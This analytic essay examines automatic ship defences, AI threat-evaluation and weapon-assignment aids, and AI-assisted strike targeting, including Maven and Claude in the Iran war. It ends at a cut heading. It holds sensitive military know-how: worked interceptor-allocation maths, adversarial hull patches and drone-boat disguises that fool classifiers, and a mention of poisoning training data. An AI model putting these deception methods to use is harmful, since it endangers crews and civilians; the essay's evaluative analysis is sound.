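Both sides had something to protect, and the technical evidence is mixed. The missiles came from near the edge of the Phalanx's arc of coverage, possibly along its blind zone. A calibration check on the gun was overdue. The gun began searching even on standby, but there is no sign that it detected either missile. The Naval Institute's article says only that the gun might have stopped them if the crew had set it to automatic and turned the ship's side to the attacker. People were responsible for leaving the gun idle, but it is much less certain that this decision caused the 37 deaths.

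The crew could also have done much to prepare without letting a machine decide when to fire. Three days earlier, an Iraqi Mirage had approached the destroyer USS Coontz. When it was 39 miles away, the Coontz's crew asked the pilot to identify himself, turned the ship so that its weapons could bear, put a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys. All of these steps were reversible. The Iraqi pilot never turned towards the Coontz, so the episode doesn't prove that they would have defeated an Exocet, but the ship would have been far better prepared for one.

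On 14 July 2006, two days into Israel's war with Hezbollah, a missile fired from the shore struck the Israeli corvette INS Hanit off Beirut, hitting near the stern and killing four of the crew. The missile is usually identified as a Chinese-designed C-802. The Hanit carried a Phalanx gun and Barak interceptor missiles, but the Israeli navy said afterwards that the automatic defences had not been operating.

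Accounts of the decision give two reasons. Israeli intelligence had not warned the ship that Hezbollah had such a missile, and many Israeli aircraft were flying nearby, which raised fears that an automatic weapon would shoot one down. Public accounts are less clear about who turned the defences off and how much the captain knew. Responsibility again seems to lie with people, including some ashore. Leaving the guns off was defensible for the two reasons given, but the choice rested on a false belief about Hezbollah's weapons.

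The Hanit's crew had to rely on intelligence for that belief. The Stark's crew had the evidence on its own consoles.

### Jarrett and Yūgiri: guns that hit friends

On 25 February 1991, four American and British warships were shelling Iraqi-occupied Faylakah Island. Iraq fired a Silkworm anti-ship missile from the shore, and the battleship USS Missouri launched chaff, the metal strips that confuse a missile's radar. The frigate USS Jarrett was two to three miles off the Missouri's port side with its Phalanx gun in automatic mode. The gun fired a short burst at the chaff, and about four rounds hit the Missouri. One went through a thin metal wall and an empty guest cabin, but nobody was hurt.

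This account comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, which says that "for some reason" the gun "malfunctioned" but gives no technical cause. The Department was tracing who might have been exposed to depleted uranium ammunition, not investigating fire control. Its estimate of four hits came from the Missouri's former executive officer.

A malfunction is plausible, because a chaff cloud drifts with the wind and a working gun should reject it as too slow. But a freshly fired chaff cartridge briefly moves much faster, so the gun may have been correctly applying its criteria to an object that nobody had considered when setting them. In either case, the gun selected its target and when to fire automatically. The Jarrett's crew was responsible for having the gun in automatic with a friendly ship in the line of fire, although the setting was understandable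 with a real missile in the air. The Department does not name the person who chose the setting.

The Phalanx's firing criteria cover only the contact, not what lies behind it, so the system could hit the Missouri without classifying the ship as an enemy. A burst fired at a real missile flying between the Missouri and the ship carrying the Phalanx could have hit the Missouri just as easily.

The Missouri's own Phalanx guns also went from standby to automatic that night but did not fire, according to The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*. The Jarrett's gun did not help stop the Silkworm. Decoys confused the missile, which crossed close behind the Missouri before the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot it down (Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm*).

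The second accident happened on 4 June 1996, during the multinational RIMPAC exercise in the Pacific. An American A-6 Intruder was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri to shoot at, but the ship's Phalanx hit the aircraft instead. Both crew members ejected and were rescued.

The Phalanx locked on to the A-6 instead of the target behind it, but the investigation found that the Yūgiri's gunnery officer had given the order to fire before the aircraft was clear of the area the gun could reach. The Phalanx could not distinguish the aircraft from the target, because both were approaching and its criteria do not include whether an object is friend or foe. The only safeguard was for a person to hold the order to fire until the aircraft had passed out of reach.

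An officer gave the order to fire when the Yūgiri shot down a friendly aircraft, so a rule requiring human approval would not have prevented this. In mechanical terms, the gun was at fault, but the officer exposed the aircraft to that error by ordering fire when there was no enemy threat and the order could have waited.

### Gravely: a close-range success

In January 2024, USS Gravely's Phalanx destroyed the Houthi missile within a nautical mile of the ship. A nautical mile is about 2,025 yards, almost exactly the range at which the gun normally opens fire, so the distance was ordinary for the Phalanx, though news coverage treated it as alarming. The worrying part was that the ship's longer-range interceptors had either missed the missile or not engaged it. Public accounts do not establish which.

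Those accounts also omit the gun's setting and who chose it. The gun was probably in automatic mode, because there were so few seconds to react, though an alert operator in manual mode could have pressed the button in time. If it was in automatic, it fired without a further human decision, and the crew's part was to switch it to that mode before the missile arrived.

The Gravely's crew had an easier choice than the Stark's, because they knew that the Houthis had such missiles and were frequently firing them at warships. Leaving the gun idle was dangerous, and the main risk of switching it to automatic was that it might fire on a friendly aircraft coming in low and fast.

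### Weighing the two errors

A captain deciding whether to switch on automatic firing has to weigh the chance that a missile arrives while it is off against the chance that something harmless meets the firing criteria while it is on. A rough calculation shows that this comparison depends heavily on who else is in the area.

Let p be the chance of a missile attack during one watch, and q the chance that automatic mode kills the people in an innocent aircraft during the same watch. Suppose that an attack on an unready ship kills 37 people, as on the Stark, and that automatic mode halves the expected deaths (an invented figure). Switching it on then saves 18.5 × p lives on average. If the innocent aircraft is a jet with a crew of two, automatic mode also kills 2 × q people on average, so it saves lives overall as long as q is less than about nine times p.

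If the innocent aircraft is an airliner with 290 people aboard, the expected loss is 290 × q, and automatic mode is worthwhile only if q is less than about a sixteenth of p. A setting that is sensible among military jets can therefore be reckless under an air route. The choice also depends on the weapon. An airliner at cruising height is far beyond the range of a Phalanx gun but well within that of an Aegis missile, so a captain may reasonably put the gun on automatic and keep the missiles on manual.

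Counting only lives leaves out other consequences. A sunk ship no longer protects the convoy, and wrongly destroying an aircraft can start a war or break an alliance. Captains also don't know p or q precisely. But the calculation helps explain what went wrong on the Stark, because p changed that evening. At eight o'clock, with one more Iraqi jet on a familiar route, it was reasonable to keep the gun out of automatic mode. By 21:05 the jet had locked its radar on to the ship and turned towards it, and p had risen enormously. The crew's worst mistake was to leave the setting unchanged after the evidence had changed.

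A crew can prepare for that by keeping the gun in automatic with hold fire on, as on the Vincennes, so that one action releases it. This setting avoids the delay of starting a weapon that is off, but as in manual mode, somebody still has to be at the panel and paying attention in the last seconds. On the Stark only one weapons console operator was on watch in the combat information centre, so this setting would have helped that crew only if more people had been at their posts.

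Engineers face a similar choice before the crew sees the system. Software that declares a track after two or three radar echoes gives earlier warning than software that waits for six, but it also reports more waves and birds as missiles. Designers of American ship self-defence systems therefore set limits on false engagements as well as on reaction time. If they allow too many false alarms, operators respond as the one on the Stark did.

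These cases cannot show how often each error occurs, because nobody investigates a night when the gun was off and no missile came, or a month in automatic when every friendly aircraft kept clear. They do show that the damage can be very unequal. The two idle defences preceded 41 deaths, while the two guns that hit friendly forces killed nobody. Little can be concluded from that difference, since a few rounds through a different part of the Missouri, or a slower ejection from the A-6, would have changed it.

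Sometimes the evidence favours neither firing nor holding fire. In 1988 the destroyer USS Chandler and the frigate USS Reuben James were escorting a convoy in the Gulf when a Silkworm missile came towards them. The Chandler's captain, Smith, was within about a minute of firing. His superior, Kelley, said afterwards that both ships had come close to firing, and that firing would have been correct but holding fire was not incorrect (Los Angeles Times' *Probe Urged in Missile Firing Near U.S. Warship*). Smith could wait until the last minute to decide, whereas a crew writing an Auto-Special rule for the same situation would have had to decide beforehand.

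## Threat ranking, weapon assignment and AI aids aboard ship

A crew that leaves automatic firing off still gets advice from its combat system. The software ranks tracks by how dangerous they seem (threat evaluation), then works out which weapon to use against which track (weapon assignment). In 1998 Chalmers wrote that the systems then at sea gave operators little help with tactical decisions in complex, fast-moving situations, and suggested adding software that would assign weapons subject to a human veto.

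### Scoring a threat

The simplest part of threat evaluation is geometry. A track's closest point of approach is the distance at which it will pass the ship if neither changes course or speed. Suppose an aircraft is at distance R, and its course relative to the ship differs by an angle θ from a direct line to the ship. Then

closest approach = R sin θ

time to closest approach = R cos θ ÷ relative speed

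An aircraft 40 km away, flying at 250 m/s and heading 10 degrees to one side of the ship, will pass 6.9 km from the ship in about 158 seconds. If it turns 10 degrees towards the ship, the closest approach falls to zero, so the computer has to keep recalculating it.

For a track heading straight for the ship, the time to impact is the distance divided by the speed. *A Novel Two-Stage Dynamic Decision Support based Optimal Threat Evaluation* (2009) estimates intent from this time and the track's heading, and scores the threat's capability separately. But time and heading are weak evidence of intent, because an airliner whose route crosses the ship's position also has a short time to arrival and a direct heading.

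Experienced crews seem to give an aircraft's closest approach and speed less weight than one might expect. Liebhaber and Feher's *Air Threat Assessment* summarised studies of US Navy personnel who had worked in air defence on Aegis ships. The studies identified 18 cues, and people typically used between six and 13 of them for any one aircraft. The six with the most weight were the aircraft's country of origin, its IFF reply, intelligence reports, its altitude, its distance from a civil air route, and its radar emissions. Closest approach and speed were among the 18 cues but not among those six.

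People began by guessing the type of aircraft, such as an airliner or a military jet. They used the guess to set a starting threat rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, and a range of values to expect for each cue. They then raised or lowered the rating as they read the data. Near a coast, for example, a speed of 250 knots added 0.2 to the rating and 500 knots added 1.8, although airliners fly at both speeds. The researchers found no sign that people switched to a different type of aircraft when a cue did not fit. Instead, people kept their first guess and, in about 36 per cent of such cases, offered an explanation for the odd reading.

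Liebhaber and Feher describe a rule-based program built on these findings. It checks the six main cues first and checks the others only if one of the six is unexpected. Its ratings correlated at 0.71 with those of 17 experienced officers and sailors, so the two sets shared about half their variation. The published significance level suggests that the comparison covered only about ten tracks. The comparison also measured the program's agreement with people, not the accuracy of either, so a program that matches experts closely may also repeat their mistakes.

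### Two threats and three interceptors

Once the software has a list of threats, it can choose the shots. Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, give the standard formula. The computer looks for the assignment with the smallest

expected loss = Σⱼ Vⱼ ∏ᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^(xᵢⱼ)

Here Vⱼ is the value at risk from threat j, and pᵢⱼ is the chance that weapon i would destroy it. The variable xᵢⱼ is 1 if the ship fires weapon i at threat j and 0 if it does not. Each shot multiplies the threat's chance of survival by 1 − pᵢⱼ, so the product is the chance that threat j survives every shot at it. The sum adds up the expected losses from all the threats. Multiplying the chances assumes that one miss does not make the next more likely.

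Suppose missile A is heading for a destroyer and missile B for a cargo ship that the destroyer is escorting. Somebody has valued the destroyer at 100 and the cargo ship at 40. The destroyer has three identical interceptors, each with a 70 per cent chance of a hit. (All these figures are invented.)

| Shots at A | Shots at B | Expected loss from A | Expected loss from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
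| 3 | 0 | 2.7 | 40 | 42.7 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 12 | 21 |
| 1 | 2 | 30 | 3.6 | 33.6 |
| 0 | 3 | 100 | 1.1 | 101.1 |

The best choice is two shots at A and one at B. The computer could also find it by assigning one interceptor at a time, each to the shot that most reduces the expected loss. The first shot at A reduces the expected loss by 70, the first at B by 28 and the second at A by 21.

This shortcut can fail when the weapons differ. Suppose the ship has only two interceptors left. The first has an 80 per cent chance of stopping A and a 70 per cent chance of stopping B, while the second has a 70 per cent chance against A and only 10 per cent against B. The shortcut assigns the first interceptor to A, because that saves the most, and then the second to A as well, for an expected loss of 46. Assigning the first to B and the second to A reduces the expected loss to 42. The computer therefore has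 to compare whole assignments, and their number grows very quickly. With 20 different interceptors and ten threats, there are 10²⁰ possible assignments.

The general weapon assignment problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Pytlak and colleagues write that solving the plain formulation with 200 weapons and 200 targets takes at least several tens of minutes. Reformulated versions can handle more than 10,000 of each when all the threats are known at the start. A single warship's problem is far smaller, so computation is unlikely to be the limiting factor.

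New threats may appear during a raid, and some shots will miss. Pytlak and colleagues therefore plan several stages ahead, carry out the first stage, and solve the problem again with the new data. In the example, the destroyer could fire one interceptor at each missile, check the results, and then fire the third at whichever missile survived, or at A if both did. That cuts the expected loss from 21 to about 15, and in 49 per cent of cases the third interceptor is not fired. This works only if the crew has time to see the result of the first shots, and a very fast missile may arrive too soon for that.

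The basic formula also gives no value to unused weapons. Pytlak and colleagues' simplest version requires every weapon to be assigned to a target, so a ship that followed it literally would fire all its weapons at the first raid. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) adds the cost of the weapons as a second quantity to minimise. If the destroyer had a fourth interceptor, its best use would be a second shot at B, which would reduce the expected loss by 8.4, but a captain who expected another raid that night might well prefer to keep it.

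### The right answer to the wrong problem

Suppose that track B is a friendly jet with a damaged transponder, as in the earlier example of doctrine statements, and that the system has labelled it hostile. The computer still recommends two shots at A and one at B, which is the best assignment given its inputs. But the shot at B has a 70 per cent chance of shooting down a friendly aircraft, and it uses an interceptor that could have been fired at A, the only real threat. A third shot at A would have cut the expected loss to the destroyer from 9 to 2.7.

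The opposite mistake is worse for the ship. If the system mislabels missile A as friendly, the computer drops it from the list and fires all three interceptors at B. It then calculates an expected loss of 1.1, when the true figure is 101.1, so an operator who looked only at the computer's estimate would think the ship was well defended.

The standard formula counts what the ship loses if a threat gets through, but nothing for destroying something that was never a threat. Engineers could add this. Let h be the probability that B is hostile, and suppose that shooting down the friendly jet would cost 200 on the same scale. One shot at B saves 28 if B is a missile and costs 140 if it is the jet. On average the shot is worth

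28h − 140(1 − h)

This is positive only if h is above 83 per cent. Firing the interceptor at A as a third shot is worth 6.3, so firing it at B is better only if h is above about 87 per cent. A system that converts an 80 per cent probability into the label "hostile" before this calculation will recommend firing at B, even though 80 per cent is below both thresholds.

The result depends on the value of 200, which people will disagree about. They may also disagree about whether a cargo ship is worth 40 when the destroyer is worth 100. These numbers, like the height limit in a firing rule, are judgments that someone made before the raid.

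### What machine learning adds

Unlike the systems described so far, whose conditions were written by a person, a machine-learning system derives its conditions from examples. Aboard ship it could classify a contact from a camera image or a sound, or flag a vessel that is moving unusually for its type. It could also predict what an opponent will do next or propose a response. *Red Mirror*, a program in a British research project, predicts where a submarine is likely to be by assuming that the submarine has detected the ship and is passing through, shadowing, attacking or withdrawing. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) uses a large language model to assign interceptors, though this is still research.

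The quality of such a system depends on its training examples, and navies have few examples of the things they most want to recognise. Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, assembled 25,262 images containing 71,501 labelled vessels to train software to spot hostile drone boats. Only 300 of those vessels, or 0.4 per cent, were drone boats, and adding many more pictures of cargo ships would do little to help the software recognise them.

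In the Naval Postgraduate School study *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions*, Johnson, Miller and colleagues (2021) add that an enemy could plant false examples in the training data. A trained network that nobody updates can be as repeatable as a written rule, so it is too broad to describe AI systems as non-deterministic, as they do, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs. But nobody can check a network's millions of numerical settings on paper the way a crew can check an Aegis rule, so testers have to try many inputs and hope they have covered the important ones.

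A classifier trained on fishing boats, ferries and patrol craft will often assign a new kind of drone boat to one of those classes, because it has no others, and may do so with a high confidence score. Such a score is useful in a calculation like the one for track B only if it is calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten of the tracks scored as 90 per cent likely to be hostile really are hostile. Engineers can check this against past data, but the result may not hold once an enemy uses different equipment or tries to fool the software.

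The Australian defence study *An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare* tried another way to rank threats, one that represents ignorance as well as uncertainty. A simpler system might give a score of 50 per cent both to a track with strong evidence for and against its being a threat and to a track with no evidence at all, but the two call for different actions. The second is a good reason to send a helicopter. The software needed further development and had no graphical display for operators.

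### A disguised boat

Reifschneider's study shows how deception works against a classifier and how a second sensor can help counter it. The study is set in a port with cameras on shore rather than aboard a warship, but ships at sea also face deception. Houthi forces have used fishing boats as camouflage for attacks on ships in the Red Sea, some with dummies aboard to look like a crew.

Reifschneider first tested patterned hull patches meant to confuse the camera software. The tests were entirely digital, though an attacker could print the designs. The patches hid the boat in up to 29 per cent of attempts. None of the 420 configurations tested made the software label a hostile boat as harmless. Hiding from the camera helps the attacker little, because a radar track with no matching camera detection is itself suspicious. Physically disguising a drone boat as a yacht is more dangerous, because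 the camera then reports a yacht where the radar shows a vessel, and the two agree.

The defence is to check whether an apparent yacht moves like a yacht. Reifschneider took recorded tracks of ordinary vessels, replaced the last part of each with a simulated attack, and tested two checks. One flagged boats moving unusually fast for their apparent type, and the other flagged boats getting closer to the port unusually fast. When supposed pleasure boats attacked directly at 15 to 20 knots from within 4 nautical miles, the first check caught 12 per cent of them and the second caught 94 to 95 per cent. Many pleasure boats travel at that speed, but few head straight for the guarded port while doing so.

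An attacker can still stay below both limits, but would then take at least 31 minutes to arrive from 6 nautical miles out, giving the defenders longer to look at the boat. However, if the boat turns towards the port late, the warning may shrink to about a minute.

Together, the checks also flagged 12.3 per cent of innocent recreational traffic. If 100 pleasure boats passed in a day, about 12 would set off the alarm, and on most days all 12 would be harmless. The operator who silenced the missile alarm on the Stark had a similar problem. Unlike in a port, software on a warship under way would also have to allow for the ship's own speed, which adds to the closing rate. For example, a destroyer sailing at 15 knots towards an anchored fishing boat closes on it at 15 knots.

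### Two trials with naval personnel

An accurate aid may be of little use if sailors ignore it or cannot follow what it is doing. NSWC Dahlgren Division (2021), a US Navy engineering centre, reported an experiment with an aid for firing high-energy lasers. A laser has to stay on a vulnerable part of its target, and the simulated aid recommended where to aim and what to do next. Twenty-six personnel took part, 10 in a laboratory and 16 remotely after the pandemic began.

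The centre reported that people using the aid responded faster, chose the correct aiming point more accurately and felt much less stressed. It gave no figures in the announcement, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Tyler Ferro, the engineer who led the work, said that sailors who did not trust an aid would "toss it aside". The tests still to come included unreasonable advice and a display of the aid's confidence, both of which matter a great deal for understanding automation bias. Until those tests are done, the experiment provides fairly good evidence that sound advice improves performance, but only weak evidence about how sailors respond to bad advice.

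*Intelligent Ship Phase 2* (Cooke and Tate, 2023) describes a simulated warship from Britain's Intelligent Ship project, with separate AI programs for navigation, engineering, damage control, mission planning and other tasks. One program, SYCOIEA, evaluates threats and recommends responses, which the operator can accept or veto depending on the setting. Another settles conflicts between the rest, such as incompatible advice from SYCOIEA and the navigation program.

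In four laboratory evaluations, experienced military advisers played the captain, air-warfare officer and other members of the command team. The scenario was a hostile blockade of the English Channel. In the last evaluation, the researchers compared separate programs with programs that exchanged information automatically. They did not include a comparison with a crew working without AI.

Connecting the programs seemed to make the operators feel less rushed. In the planning and transit parts of the scenario, it also seemed to reduce their awareness of the situation, and they became less inclined to trust the automation. This may be because people understand a plan less well when they do not work it out themselves, or because the operators used the connected version first and had more practice by the time they tried the other. Cooke and Tate call the results only indicative, because the study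 had five runs, a handful of operators and little training.

In the earlier evaluations, operators kept asking each other aloud whether the system was doing what they had told it to do, because many automatic processes gave little or no confirmation. The team built a status display to fix this, but the laboratory's servers could not run it alongside everything else.

### Fielded, tested and announced

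Navies and manufacturers often use similar language to describe programmes at very different stages. The table separates the programmes by the stage each had reached at the date shown.

| System | Stage |
|---|---|
| Aegis software updates from Red Sea combat | Fielded by March 2024 |
| SensorMAX, which classifies underwater sounds | Tested at sea, July 2026 |
| Intelligent Ship, including SYCOIEA | Tested in a laboratory, reported April 2023 |
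| Laser fire-control aid | Tested in simulation, reported July 2021 |
| Camera system for five American destroyers | Production contract, October 2026 |
| Decision aids for the Integrated Combat System | Concept, February 2023 |
| Pentagon software to identify missile threats | Call for proposals, September 2026 |

*US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks* (Eckstein, 2024) describes how the Navy used real engagements to update Aegis. Crews sent in their radar and combat-system data with their own account of each engagement, and specialists looked for changes in enemy behaviour and better ways to set up the ships' systems. An aircraft carrier's strike group tried the new software before the Navy sent it to ships in the Middle East. The process took about five months from the first shootdowns in October 2023, because the Navy had arranged to release small changes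 without waiting for the next major version. Rear Admiral Wilson Marks reported "a significant increase in capability" but would not say what had changed, so it is unclear whether any of the updates involved machine learning.

*US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (Peck, 2026) describes a test of SensorMAX near Hawaii. Helicopters dropped sonobuoys, which are floating underwater microphones, and the software helped crews identify what they heard. According to Lockheed Martin, which makes SensorMAX, operators on the ground retrained it on new sounds in minutes and sent the updated version to the helicopters. Quick retraining is valuable when an enemy submarine makes an unfamiliar noise, but it leaves little time to check that the software still recognises the sounds it learned earlier.

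The camera system is closer to routine use. It will detect, track and classify nearby vessels with ordinary and infrared cameras, and warn of those on a dangerous course. Naval Today's *Five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers to get AI vessel detection tech* (2026) reports that its results will appear in the combat information centre as well as on the bridge. The contract gives the system no control over weapons, but an officer deciding whether a boat is a threat may well consider its classification. The supplier can also update the software at sea, so a crew that has learned the old version's mistakes may have to learn new ones during a deployment.

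The Integrated Combat System is a more ambitious plan to use one set of software on all the US Navy's surface ships. In *How the US Navy is creating the ‘nirvana of one combat system’* (Eckstein, 2023), Rear Admiral Fred Pyle described ships whose systems would together work out the best course of action from the ships' positions and remaining weapons. In the formula, the computer would choose among the whole group's interceptors. If two destroyers with one interceptor each faced missiles A and B without coordinating, both would fire at A, and the expected loss would be 49. If they coordinated, they would fire one interceptor at each missile and reduce the expected loss to 42. A misidentified contact would also affect every ship's part of the plan.

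The Pentagon's September 2026 request concerns space and missile threats generally and does not mention ships in particular, but it gives an official view of what existing tools do badly. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that these tools have trouble telling closely spaced objects apart, following new threats and keeping threat descriptions up to date. Better weapon assignment would not solve these problems, because they all affect its inputs.

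These examples are American and British, and they provide little evidence of what Asian or other European navies have put into service. None is a machine-learning aid publicly known to recommend shots on a deployed warship.

### What a crew would need

Babick's July 2026 article *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027* considers shipboard AI from the position of a destroyer's executive officer, the second in command. Most of its examples involve maintenance, paperwork and emergency procedures, but Babick's demands apply at least as strongly to weapons.

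Babick requires, at minimum, that the software run on the ship's own computers. Satellite links can fail, an enemy can jam them, and a ship that transmits may give away its position. Weapon assignment for one ship meets this requirement fairly easily because the calculation is small. Coordinating a group is harder because a destroyer that loses its link has to choose its own shots without knowing what its neighbour is firing at. The software therefore needs a sensible way to fall back to the single-ship problem.

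Babick also wants the software to show the reasons for each recommendation and the level of confidence in it. Liebhaber and Feher had proposed a similar display for threat ratings, which listed every cue the program used, with bars showing how far each one raised or lowered the rating. An operator could see, for example, that a track ranked high mainly because of its altitude, and then check the altitude.

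Confidence is harder to display. The air-defence officers whom Liebhaber and Feher consulted disliked numerical threat ratings because they thought the numbers implied false precision, and preferred "high", "medium" and "low". Those labels are reasonable for deciding which track to look at first. But in deciding whether to fire at track B, 80 and 90 per cent led to opposite answers, and both would probably appear as "high". A number would be better for that decision if the navy had good evidence that it was calibrated, but without that evidence the officers' suspicion seems right.

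Babick's last concern is whether losing the software in a serious fight would leave the crew with a weakness it had not trained for. When Liebhaber and Feher wrote, air-defence teams still kept their lists of important contacts by hand, on a status board or on paper. A team that has always had the computer's list may be slow to make its own. Trainers could test this by switching the ranking off halfway through an exercise and timing how long the team takes to rebuild it. Time for such drills may be hard to find because, according to Babick, watchstanders often work six hours on and six off for weeks.

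## AI in fleet headquarters, strike planning and uncrewed vessels

AI adoption has gone further in the headquarters that choose a destroyer's Tomahawk targets than in the ship's combat information centre. For operations at sea, the headquarters is usually a maritime operations centre. *Accelerate Human-Machine Teaming in the Maritime Operations Center*, an article from the maritime security forum CIMSEC, describes these centres as the decision hubs of the US Navy's numbered fleets, such as the Fifth Fleet in the Gulf. Their staffs run campaigns and manage groups of ships.

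Headquarters staff mostly work on longer timescales than a ship's crew. American air planners, for example, have for decades used a 72-hour cycle to plan each day's flights, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The difficulty for headquarters staff is the amount of material they have to work through.

Software that merges sighting reports must determine which ones describe the same ship. If a satellite photographs a tanker at noon and a patrol aircraft reports a tanker 15 nautical miles away an hour later, this could be one ship moving at 15 knots or two ships. A language model can then condense several hundred such reports into a page for the admiral. Other programs compare courses of action, such as two routes that need different amounts of fuel and time, or nominate targets and match weapons to them. An early mistake carries through to later steps. If the merging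 software treats two tankers as one, the admiral's page lists only one, and nobody reading it has a reason to look for another.

### One target, from image to order

The main American software for this work is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It came out of Project Maven, a programme that began in 2017 to bring AI to the armed forces. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) reports more than 100,000 by September 2026. In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026). Public accounts describe its use in fleet headquarters in much less detail than its use in joint headquarters such as US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East.

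The table follows an imaginary target, a truck carrying an anti-ship missile, parked beside a warehouse near a hostile port. It combines CSIS's description of the software with published accounts of American targeting practice.

| Step | What the software does | Human check |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Marks the truck in a drone's video with a yellow box and a label | An analyst confirms or rejects the label |
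| Nomination | Shows the truck on a map with other intelligence about the site | Staff decide whether to propose it as a target, and may have the intelligence vetted |
| Weapon matching | Ranks available weapons and aircraft by time to strike, distance and fuel | An operator chooses one |
| Approval | Shows friendly forces and civilians nearby | A commander decides whether the truck is a lawful target and whether to strike it |
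| Order | Passes on the order | The firing unit checks that it can carry out the strike safely |
| Assessment | Displays new images of the site | Analysts judge what the strike hit |

An analyst who confirms the label checks that the object is a truck, and the operator who picks a missile checks that it can arrive in time, but neither check would reveal that families were now sheltering in the warehouse. Only the vetting and the commander's review address whether civilians are present, and the vetting is optional, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. A target can therefore pass several human checks without anyone having looked for civilians in recent images.

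The first check also catches only false alarms, such as a tractor that the software has labelled as a missile truck, and not missile trucks that the software missed. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects with about 60 per cent accuracy, and less than 30 per cent in bad conditions, against 84 per cent for human analysts. The models have probably improved since. In any case, the comparison only applies to images that an analyst has time to see. A senior engineer at Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one person would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's imagery. Without software, most of that imagery would go unexamined.

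In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American army corps using Maven matched the output of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. CSIS analysts write that Maven's speed need not come at the expense of rigour, which may be right for counting vehicles or finding the nearest aircraft. But a cell of 20 is much less likely to include someone who happens to know that a building has changed hands.

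### What language models and agents add

A language model lets staff ask the system questions in ordinary English, such as which launchers have moved since Tuesday. The model can also look for patterns across thousands of detections. An unnamed official at the agency that produces Maven's image-recognition models credited language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from image recognition. CSIS gives no measurements to support either figure.

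During the Iran war, the model in Maven was Anthropic's Claude. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used it to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. Accounts differ on how far this went. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. American officials told the New York Times, in an article reprinted by the Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The difference may be partly one of wording, because if an officer approves a "point of interest" without much checking, the software has in practice chosen the target.

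Unlike a chatbot, a software agent carries out a task of several steps without waiting for a person at each one. In June 2026 the Pentagon, which now uses the name Department of War, announced Agent Network, a set of agents that will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options within seconds. The announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, stresses that the system "does not autonomously select or strike targets". It also promises testing throughout development and fielding, so it is not evidence that commanders already depend on the system.

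Software that offers a few options is at level 3 of the ten-level scale of automation. A commander who receives three options from Agent Network can refuse all of them, but the agents have already discarded the others. If the agents missed a report that one site is now a clinic, all three options may include an attack on it. The official promise covers the choice among options but does not cover how anyone checks the search that produced them.

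Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* reports a doubt about such agents from Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP. He argues that a language model performs a limited number of operations for each token, or piece of text, that it produces, so a task that needs more operations than its tokens allow will lead to invented answers. A model can partly overcome this limit by working through a problem at greater length or handing the calculation to an ordinary program. Good conventional software already exists for weapon assignment, for example.

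The other doubt, about supervision, is harder to answer. A defence intelligence security official who was not part of the programme described great enthusiasm for letting staff build their own agents, but thought governing all of them would be nearly impossible. A headquarters may know who approved a strike without knowing which of several hundred agents filtered the reports, or whether somebody had changed that agent's instructions the week before.

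Jensen is more optimistic in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* and finds that small staffs with AI agents produce better options faster than large traditional staffs. The Pentagon office that leads Agent Network supported the study. Jensen also wants officers who can verify recommendations and take over if the network fails, the same skill Babick feared a destroyer's crew might lose.

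### A thousand targets in a day

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. That is an average of one every 86 seconds. According to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, the total had passed 13,000 after 38 days, an average of about one every four minutes.

Reviewers work in parallel, so nobody had to approve a target in 86 seconds. With 20 reviewers on duty around the clock, each of the 1,000 targets could have about 29 minutes of one person's time, or nearly five hours with 200 reviewers. Public accounts do not give the actual number of reviewers.

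Staff had also prepared many of the targets before the war. If a thorough check of a fixed site, with new satellite images and a search of public sources, takes four hours, 20 people working eight-hour days could check a thousand sites in 25 days. The United States and Israel chose when to attack, so they could have finished such checks first. But a missile launcher that appears on the morning of the attack may drive away before anyone can complete a four-hour check.

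For fixed sites, then, the problem is volume, because striking more targets leads to more mistakes even if each check is as good as before. Suppose that 1 per cent of the entries on a target list are wrong in a way that would kill civilians, and that reviewers catch nine out of ten of them. A force that strikes 100 targets a day would make one mistake every ten days on average. At 1,000 targets a day, it would make one every day. To get back to one every ten days, the reviewers would have to catch 99 out of 100 wrong entries.

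This argument has a limit. If faster targeting only means striking the same list of targets in fewer days, the total number of mistakes stays the same, and a shorter war may spare lives in other ways. If it also makes the list longer, the total rises. Staff also have less time to learn from one mistake before making the next.

Speed clearly helps in other parts of the work. The Washington Institute reports that the head of US Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with cutting the time to get intelligence to aircraft crews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. As aboard ship, automating warnings is much easier to justify than speeding up the approval of a lethal strike, particularly on a building that has stood for years.

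### The school at Minab

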